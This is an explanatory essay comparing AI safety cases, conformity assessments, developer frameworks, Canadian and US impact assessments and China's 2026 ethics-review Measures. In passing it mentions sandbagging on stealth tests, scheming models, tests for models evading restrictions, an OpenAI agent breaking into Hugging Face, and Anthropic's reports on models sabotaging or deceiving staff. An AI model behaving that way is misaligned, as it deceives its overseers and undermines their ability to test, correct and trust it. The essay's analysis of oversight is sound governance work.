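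The Knight Capital example is weak, since the loss was below the reviewers' own threshold. Neither accident shows that a scheming model could cause severe harm without stealth, because nobody was trying to do harm. But in comparing models with employees, DeepMind assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that they can. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy to support that assumption, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling. They also thought the cited papers showed that situational awareness is relevant to safety and a matter of degree, but not that a model needs a certain minimum of it to be dangerous.

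The reviewers judged the evidence for the second premise by asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably do well on these particular tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason is that a capable model might fail the tests deliberately, which is called sandbagging, and DeepMind had offered no proof that this was not happening. Sandbagging seems rather unlikely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is a greater worry with later models, because failing a stealth test is weaker evidence of inability the better a model is at stealth.

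DeepMind had also not explained what would cause the case to lapse. This case needed an expiry condition more than most because it relied partly on the AI lacking situational awareness. That ability makes an AI product more useful, so DeepMind had commercial reasons to keep improving it.

Most of these gaps would be easy to fix. DeepMind could have defined severe harm in a sentence and described the system in a page. The objections to the evidence are harder to answer, and the reviewers doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever justify a decision with so much at stake. Their review also came late, about ten months after Google's June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Google had already released newer models. Four person-months of work costs little compared with training a frontier model, but reviewers can influence a release only if they start while the developer is still building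 the model.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Safety engineers debated the value of safety cases long before AI companies wrote any. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned for years that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

The standard example is a Royal Air Force aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009 and found the safety case riddled with errors. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork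 and left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that he was condemning a bad one. He wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter, have people who know the aircraft write them, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

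Leveson proposes trying to show that the system is unsafe rather than that it is safe. Barrett and colleagues did something similar with the Gemini case, writing three counter-cases. In the first, they criticised the use of the tests. In the second, they criticised the reliance on human overseers, who may tire, trust the machine too much or face more output than they can read. In the third, they argued that testing a product is never enough without checks on the organisation that makes it. Aviation and nuclear power already have such checks.

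This is a good answer as long as the reviewer wants to find faults. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, the defence firm QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that the firm had been far too compliant.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on developers to assess themselves. Before selling a high-risk system, meaning one whose use or product type brings the strictest duties, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the law's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, the developer does this without an outside body, under a procedure called internal control.

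The developer first checks that it has a proper quality management system. It then compares its technical file with the legal requirements, and checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the file. If every check passes, the developer signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database.

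The technical file covers the system's intended purpose, design, training data, test results and known risks, what the developer did about those risks, and how humans are to oversee the system. The developer has to keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but does not have to publish it. European law therefore adopts only half of the view that developers should argue their own case in public. The developer assesses the system, but patients and rival experts cannot check the developer's reasoning.

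Some systems must also be checked by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the developer must use one if it has not fully applied the official technical standards, or if there are none. Products that already needed a notified body under other EU laws still need one. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. If that were the only rule that applied, the developer of the triage chatbot could do the assessment itself. But software that guides medical decisions usually counts as a medical device, so a notified body would probably have to examine the chatbot.

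Little of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national arrangements for conformity assessment.

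The delay is partly justified, because a developer that assesses itself without an agreed standard judges its work by its own reading of the law. But the delay also leaves hiring software without a compulsory assessment for another sixteen months.

The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. A component now counts only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so software intended solely for convenience or efficiency does not count. The European Union lets the developer determine the intended purpose, which gives the developer some influence over whether its product needs the assessment.

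### Model reports and state laws

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU uses a document much closer to a safety case. A developer can meet its duties under the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a model report around the time they release such a model. The report must describe the model, its risks and its safeguards, and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It should also set out the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, which the Gemini case lacked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to the code, but Meta refused to sign when it came out. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

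California and New York rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the assessment and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

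All of these rules require developers to report serious incidents as well, but the deadlines differ:

| Rule | Main document | Who can read it | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | Technical file | Authorities, on request | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Model report | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
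| California's SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | The public | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public | 72 hours |

Offshore oil work cannot begin until the regulator accepts a safety case, but AI developers can release a system without anyone accepting the documents they write under these rules. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but it would normally act after the release. In California, a company can be penalized for publishing nothing, lying or breaking its own framework, but not for making a weak argument, so its critics have to find the weakness and persuade others that it matters.

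### OpenAI's framework and release gates

Leading developers had written safety policies before these laws existed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three provided for evaluations, typically during training and before and after deployment, and for halting development or deployment if safeguards proved inadequate.

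OpenAI has since written the *Frontier Governance Framework* specifically for regulators. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that the document is meant to show how the company's practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. The framework defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so a reader at least knows what the company is promising to prevent.

The framework sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. In biology and chemistry, a model is in the first tier if it offers little beyond what a search engine finds. It reaches the second if it gives novices meaningful help with making a known threat, and the third if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Tests before deployment indicate whether a model may have moved up a tier. OpenAI treats a round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or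 tools may later bring out more ability. It has also sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

If the remaining risk is too high, the company will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it writes down why, and what foreseeable conditions would make that justification fail. Every six months it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, but it can skip an update if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

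The framework has two weaknesses. OpenAI has only an exploratory method for assessing harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and expects to deal with much of it by monitoring after release. It also "may" consult outside experts, but doesn't have to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, also leaves the decision to the company. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

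After its agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to apply stricter checks to training as well as release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company said it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward.

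OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared six weeks later. The company said developers should now have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

The guidelines address confirmation bias directly. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team must look for weaknesses in the safety case, assess the risk independently, and write a dissent report. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security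 flaw, a plan to pause all affected training must start at once.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the idea to a model's whole life. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the document in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model passes through three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. Before each move, a safety review has to cover both the model and its safeguards.

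During research, OpenAI isolates and monitors the model because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Letting staff use the model is a large step because it can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing this, staff test whether the model tries to get round restrictions, and replay records of past programming work to see how the model would behave. Before release, as 日本時事新聞 reported, they run more tests and publish the results in a system card. The most capable models also go to outside testers, and staff look again at the alarms that monitoring raised while employees were using the model.

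The review before employees start using a model is the most valuable part of this approach, because the laws concentrate on release and a model with access to a company's source code can do damage long before then. It is also the least visible to outsiders. OpenAI publishes a system card when it launches a model, but no comparable report when it first gives one to its employees.

David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

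Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed, made a separate complaint in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. One of the three had helped lead OpenAI's safety-case programme. The reasons for the dismissals are in dispute, but the fear would be damaging whatever the reasons were, because a dissent report is of little use if its author is worried about losing a job over it.

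### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's safety policy has used a similar idea. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes the company's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work or deceive its staff. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It published more reports in 2026, including one on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR has externally reviewed several of them.

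A developer writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough and has to support it, whereas a developer writing a risk report has to estimate how large the danger is, and can publish an uncomfortable answer without having failed at the task. Haddon-Cave wanted something close to this when he proposed renaming the safety case. The developer still chooses the evidence and makes the estimate, though, and may release the model even if the estimate is higher than it hoped.

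## The view that the organisation using the system should assess each use

Even a developer that argues its case honestly has to guess where customers will use the product. A mistake by the triage chatbot could kill a patient in an emergency department, while in a travel clinic its mistakes would mostly delay somebody's vaccination. Some people therefore want each organisation to assess its own use, whatever the developer has already published.

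Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model. One of their examples was phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email often has no information about whether the sender is a marketing department or a thief, so testing the model cannot settle whether the email is harmful. The claim seems too strong for a few dangers, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous almost anywhere. But the claim fits most of the decisions that public offices, banks and employers make with AI.

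Measurements also depend on the setting. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with self-driving cars. Companies testing such cars in California had to report how often the cars dropped out of self-driving mode. The rate depends on the software and on the roads, vehicles and conditions that each company chose, so a good record on quiet suburban streets is weak evidence of how a car would perform in a city centre. A benefits office that relies on another agency's accuracy figure has the same problem.

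In 2018 the AI Now Institute, then a research group at New York University, turned the idea into a procedure for public agencies and called it an algorithmic impact assessment. An agency would examine a system's likely effects before acquiring it, publish the results, let outside researchers study the system, invite public comment, and give people a way to challenge decisions. A year later, Canada's federal government adopted the name and much of the procedure, but did not require a public comment period.

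### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to such a decision, even if an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive therefore covers a program that sorts visa applications for an officer, but not one that summarises the officer's meetings.

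Before putting such a system into use, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Staff fill it in at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, to check that the answers still match the system they built.

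Many of the answers carry a fixed number of points. In one example from an older public copy of the Government of Canada's code, a "Yes" adds three points and a "No" adds none. The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169.

Suppose a department buys a system that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends whether to grant or refuse each one. An officer makes the decision. The department's answers might produce these scores, which are invented, although the maximums are real:

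| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Disability benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The department then adds up its mitigation points. It can earn up to 10 for consulting people and up to 67 for measures such as checking data quality, keeping audit trails, protecting privacy and offering a way to appeal. It deducts 15 per cent from the raw score only if it earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 available points, which takes 62.

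The score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 up.

If the department earns 60 mitigation points, which is 78 per cent of the maximum, the score stays at 98. Since 98 is 58 per cent of 169, the system is at Level III, "high impact".

If the department earns two more points before launch, perhaps by consulting a disability organisation it had overlooked, it has 62 points and can take the deduction. The score then falls to 83.3, or 49 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. The deduction has the same effect on any raw score from 86 to 99.

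Consulting a disability organisation is a good idea, but it is hard to see why those two points should matter so much when the previous sixty changed nothing. The department still has the same software and applicants. Under the requirements in force until 2025, it would no longer have needed a human to make the final decision, so it could have removed the officer.

The weights are also odd, because the questions about data can add more points than the questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions would get 52 points from them, or 31 per cent of the total, which is only enough for Level II. It would reach Level III only if its answers in other areas were also bad.

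The rule for missing information is worse, because a department that knows less about its system can face lighter duties. If the department does not know the answer to a question, the instructions say to select the option with the lowest score. Suppose the supplier of the disability system refuses to explain how the algorithm works or where its training data came from. Under this rule, the department's algorithm score might fall from 11 to 5 and its data score from 30 to 22. The raw score would then be 84, just under 50 per cent, and the system would be at Level II without any mitigation. Giving unknown answers the highest score would fix this and also give departments a reason to press suppliers for answers.

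### What each level requires

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), a draft from the previous November, sets out the proposed changes. The table gives the main requirements before the amendments, with the proposed training rules for comparison.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
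|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision |
| Staff training before June 2025 | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Staff training proposed in 2024 | Use of the system and how to explain it | Same as Level I | Also technical aspects; recurring | Same as Level III |
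| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The rule on human decisions seems to have survived the amendments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), published in November, still describes it as a requirement for the two highest levels, though it cites the 2023 text.

The proposed training rules went further than the old ones in most respects. They covered every employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions about an automated system, at every level, and matched the training to each person's role. An officer handling disability claims would learn how to use the system and explain its recommendations, and at Level III would also study how it works. But the draft dropped the old requirement for proof that staff at Level IV had completed their courses.

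The peer review is weaker than its name suggests, because departments contact and select the reviewers themselves, as the Government of Canada (2025) instructs in its guide to these reviews. Outsiders can still check the published review or a plain summary of it. Under the draft amendments, reviewers would examine the completed questionnaire as well as the system, which would make it harder for a department to choose convenient answers.

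Another proposal would make departments record complaints, unexpected effects and each case where an official overrules the system. These records could be more useful than any question on the form. If officers overruled a third of the disability system's refusals, the department would know something was wrong, and if they overruled none, it would want to check whether they were reading the files.

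### American federal agencies

The United States sorts systems with a definition and a list instead of a score. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the rules for federal agencies in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Most of the memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also requires precautions for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

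An agency must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding who gets federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, hiring and firing federal employees, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreigners who want to enter the country, and diagnosing patients. The disability benefit system would be on the list from the start, and consultation would not remove it.

An official can still exempt a listed use by stating in writing that it does not meet the definition. Having a human check the output does not determine whether a use meets it. But an agency could argue that its officers treat the recommendation as one consideration among many, so it isn't a principal basis for the decision. That may be true only when the office has no backlog.

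Before using a high-impact system, the agency has to test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. It also has to write an impact assessment covering:

- what the system is for, and how its expected benefits compare with the existing process;
- whether the data and the model suit that purpose;
- how using the system, or not using it, could affect privacy and civil rights;
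- what it will cost and save;
- when the agency will assess it again.

Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment and record any concerns. The official who accepts the risk then receives those comments and signs the document. Requiring a signature is sensible because a named official who read a warning and went ahead will find it harder to blame the software later.

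Vought also requires periodic training for operators, specific to the system and how they use it. Staff at the benefits office, for instance, would need to know which medical forms the system tends to misread. After launch, the agency must keep monitoring the system and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by its decisions must be able to get a human review and appeal.

Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid. Small pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the precautions where practicable and let people opt out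 where possible. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all of the precautions, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met the requirements. They must stop any use that does not. OMB can ask to see the documents, but no outside auditor checks them. Agencies need not publish their impact assessments, but they must publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a listed use is not high-impact, or state that they have none.

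The Chief AI Officer is also in an awkward position, because the same person has to promote AI in the agency, oversee compliance with the precautions and decide when to waive them. An officer whose superiors want faster adoption will be under pressure to judge that a precaution is an unacceptable obstacle and waive it.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU makes developers responsible for most of the assessment, but Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using certain high-risk systems.

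The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as a company running a public hospital. They must assess all the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, except those in critical infrastructure. Any deployer must also assess its use of AI that scores people's creditworthiness, or that evaluates risk and sets prices for life and health insurance.

The assessment has to describe:

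- how the deployer will use the system in its own work;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what specific harm those people could suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

A public hospital using the triage chatbot could take much of this from its impact questionnaire, adding who watches over the chatbot at night and how a patient who waited too long can complain. The hospital could reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one by the developer, if it is still accurate. It would have to notify the national authority of the results, using a template from the EU's AI Office, but would not need the authority's permission to go ahead. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database.

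The limits on who must carry out an assessment are hard to reconcile with this view. A city council that screens job applicants with high-risk software must assess the effect on their rights, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software on far more applicants does not have to. New York City's bias audit law does apply to private employers.

None of this is compulsory yet, because the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers this duty too.

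The Netherlands started earlier, in 2021, when Data School, a research group at Utrecht University, developed a similar assessment for the Dutch interior ministry. Dutch government bodies then tried it on 15 of their algorithms between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, according to the university's Centre for Digital Humanities. In its report on the trial, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended clarifying how the assessment relates to the others an organisation may have to carry out. This clarification will matter more from 2027, when a public hospital may have to complete both a data protection assessment and the Article 27 assessment.

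### What completed assessments contain

Canada has the longest public record of these assessments. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reported that departments had published 22 by August 2024, more than four years after new systems had to comply with the government's directive. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined the 409 systems in the government's first AI register, released in November 2025. Of those systems, 86 per cent were for internal use and some were still early projects, so many would not need an assessment. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show how many departments have ignored the directive.

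The Treasury Board secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) included a proposal to verify departments' compliance.

The published assessments often lack detail. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines one for a system that sorts applications for temporary visas. Only nine of its 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer, so the form reveals little about how officers use the system, what constraints they work under, or who the applicants are. Knowledge of these matters is supposed to make the deployer's assessment better than the developer's. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 revision of the questionnaire added more detailed questions and more space for explaining impacts. But the visa form has the same number of questions as the current version, so the revision does not seem to have solved the problem.

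The scores are hard to compare. One Government of Canada assessment gave a system that helps officers prioritise Employment Insurance cases a raw score of 30 and placed it at Level I. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists another system, which picks out insurance claims worth recalculating, with a raw score of only 27 but at Level II. Most likely, the departments used versions of the form with different maximum scores, or mitigation lowered the first result. A citizen who sees only the two raw scores would rank the systems in the wrong order.

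Canadian officials told Kaye that early assessments were weaker when IT departments did them. This is unsurprising, since someone who maintains software may not know what happens to a claimant whose payment stops. The secretariat now recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, and departments must consult their lawyers.

The people affected by a system can also help assess it. When San José, California, tested cameras that spotted potholes and illegal dumping, the software also learned to detect tents and lived-in vehicles. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how the city's privacy office worked with researchers on an assessment that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. A homeless person could raise objections that no official would think of, but would have nowhere to record them on a form with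 65 mostly closed questions.

Canada's published record cannot show whether an assessment has ever stopped a project, because departments have to publish only the final version, shortly before launch. If the first assessment persuades a department to abandon a project, there is nothing to publish. The record would therefore look the same whether assessments had stopped some projects or none. A department that has worked on a system for two years is unlikely to cancel it over a questionnaire completed in the last month before launch.

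Experience with older kinds of impact assessment is discouraging. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review not specific to AI, found signs that many assessments are limited at best, or missing for the policies that most need them. It also warns that much of the literature it covers is dated and that academics find it easier to criticise than to praise.

### Assessing a system that someone else built

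The obvious objection to this view is that deployers cannot inspect the inner workings of the systems they buy. The hospital did not train the chatbot, and many suppliers will refuse to hand over their models. Even with access to the model, the benefits office may have no one who could understand it.

A deployer can learn a lot about a system without seeing inside it. Vought's memorandum requires agencies without access to the code, model or data to test another way, either by questioning the system and observing the answers or by sending test cases to the supplier and getting the results back. The first method is much better, because a supplier that runs the test can also make the results look good. The memorandum also encourages agencies to check that suppliers have not trained their systems on the test data.

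The benefits office could run 1,000 old applications that experienced officers had decided with care through the system and see which ones it gets wrong. If the system fails people with chronic pain, for example, the test would show that it does, though not why. That would be enough for the office to refuse the product or send those applications straight to an officer. The supplier could not easily do this test, because it lacks the files and may not know how the office interprets its own rules.

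A large customer can also demand access in the contract. Canada's directive requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to examine and test it, or have outside experts do so, for an audit, investigation or court case. A small town buying one licence probably cannot insist on this.

Testing from outside works least well for rare failures. If the disability system mishandles one applicant's file in 5,000, a test on 1,000 files will probably miss the problem. Unannounced updates to the underlying model can also make the deployer's test out of date. The deployer needs the developer's help with both problems, so its assessment can add to the developer's but not replace it.

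Small organisations may also repeat each other's work. The Dutch report recommended that public bodies coordinate their assessments, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Too much coordination would defeat the purpose, since every town would end up relying on one town's assessment. But towns could share the tests of the software, leaving each small town to write its own account of the residents, the staff and what happens when the system is wrong, which is the part it is best placed to do.

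## The view that an ethics committee should review the project

Tests and questionnaires usually assess a system that somebody has already decided to build. People who favour ethics committees want a panel to ask, before that decision, whether the system is worth building and who would be worse off because of it.

Suppose a food delivery company plans software that predicts the lowest fee each courier will accept for a trip. The better the software predicts, the less the couriers earn, and those who most need the work will earn the least. An evaluation might show that the predictions are right 95 per cent of the time, but no test result can settle whether this is efficient pricing or exploitation. Somebody has to judge that, and the company's pricing team is badly placed to do it.

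For half a century, medicine has had committees judge whether research is ethical. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed the course of syphilis in about 400 Black men in Alabama without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The plan itself was wrong, so better measurement would not have helped the men. In 1974 Congress required institutions that wanted federal health research grants to set up review boards. US rules require each board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution.

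These boards protect the people who take part in a study. Under the rules, they are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the findings. The couriers are not taking part in any study, so a medical board would not consider them. The Chinese government and Stanford University have since set up reviews that also cover people outside the study.

### China's 2026 Measures

In September 2023, China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general rules for ethics reviews across the sciences, from animal experiments to AI. In 2026, ten departments added the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial). They adopted the text on 20 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published it two weeks later.

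The Measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee. The draft asked for one only "where conditions permit", but the ministries dropped that phrase, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

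The duty is still narrower than it sounds. The Measures refer to Article 4 of the 2023 rules, under which China's Ministry of Science and Technology requires a committee only if an organisation's research involves ethically sensitive areas, and a company could argue that its research does not. The Measures also cover research and development rather than use, so the firm that builds the triage chatbot would need a review, but a hospital that buys it probably would not.

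The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The 2023 rules also require at least seven members, both men and women, and somebody from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend a full meeting. They may invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but these advisers cannot vote.

The head of the project applies by submitting a file that covers the project's aims, funding and staff, how the algorithms work, where the data comes from, how the team will test the system and who is meant to use it. The file must also include an assessment of the ethical risks, a plan for preventing them and responding to emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules.

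The committee then considers six matters. The questions about the triage chatbot in the last column are invented:

| Criterion | What the committee considers | A question about the triage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks | Do patients wait because triage is slow, or because there are no beds? |
| Fairness | Choice of training data; measures against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Does it underrate people who describe pain in a second language? |
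| Control and reliability | Performance in extreme situations; users' power to intervene | What happens when sixty people arrive after a train crash? |
| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, logic and risks | Is the one-line reason the real reason for the rating? |
| Accountability | Records of data, models and decisions; staff qualifications | Could anyone reconstruct a decision a year later? |
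| Privacy | Protection of data during collection, storage and use | Does the developer keep what patients type? |

An engineer could answer the question about the train crash with a simulation, but answering the question about beds takes someone who knows the hospital and is free to call the project a waste of money. Chinese regulators use percentages to test chatbots, but the Measures give no weights or pass mark, so two committees could both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions on the same file.

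The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, approve it with changes or refuse it, though it can take longer on complex cases. It must suggest the changes or give reasons for refusing. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee.

After a project is approved, its head must report any change in the risks, and the committee should normally review the project again within 12 months. The committee can then suspend or end the work. The second review is important because the first may take place when there is little more than a plan. Reviewing a project early makes it easier to change or abandon, but the committee has to rely on the team's guesses about what the finished system will do.

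Two members can review small changes to an approved plan, routine follow-ups, and projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. If either member has doubts, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours.

### Expert re-examination, exemptions and penalties

Three kinds of project need a second review by experts whom the government assembles:

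- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk.

For these projects, the committee's approval is only preliminary. The organisation applies to the provincial authorities, or to a ministry if it belongs to the central government, and a group of experts has 30 days to check whether the committee followed the rules and reached a reasonable view. The committee bases its final decision on the experts' opinion and should then review the project at least every six months. In an emergency, the committee has 36 hours for its own review.

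The triage chatbot affects people's health, but its developer could argue it is not highly autonomous because a nurse can change every rating. American agencies can make a similar argument about software that only advises an official.

A project can skip the second review if it has to go through a registration, filing or approval process that includes ethical requirements. The Measures mention the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Since most public chatbots need a filing, many of the systems that can influence opinion will probably never go to the experts for the second review, though they still need the committee's own review. The Geopolitechs commentary says companies must also submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the 37 articles requires this.

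The Measures create no penalties of their own, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. Officials have to punish violations under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The law on scientific progress, which covers ethics, lets officials halt a project, take back public money and confiscate illegal earnings. A private company that skips the review and earns nothing illegally has less to fear, unless it also mishandles data.

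Organisations have to register their committees and any listed projects on a national platform and send the government annual reports, but they do not have to publish the committees' decisions. A Canadian can at least read the form that a department filled in about its software, whereas a Chinese courier has no right under the Measures to learn what a committee thought of the program that sets the fees.

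### Service centres

A start-up with eight employees cannot form a seven-member committee that includes an ethicist and a lawyer. The Measures therefore let local governments and ministries set up service centres to review projects for others. An organisation must use one if it has no committee or if its committee is not capable of doing the review. A developer who works alone must also use one.

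A centre can also do the expert re-examination. The final text bars it from doing both reviews of the same project, a rule that AI Safety in China says was not in the draft. But the Measures do not stop a centre from advising a company on how to pass and then reviewing its application. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, is preparing a centre that will both review AI projects and advise companies.

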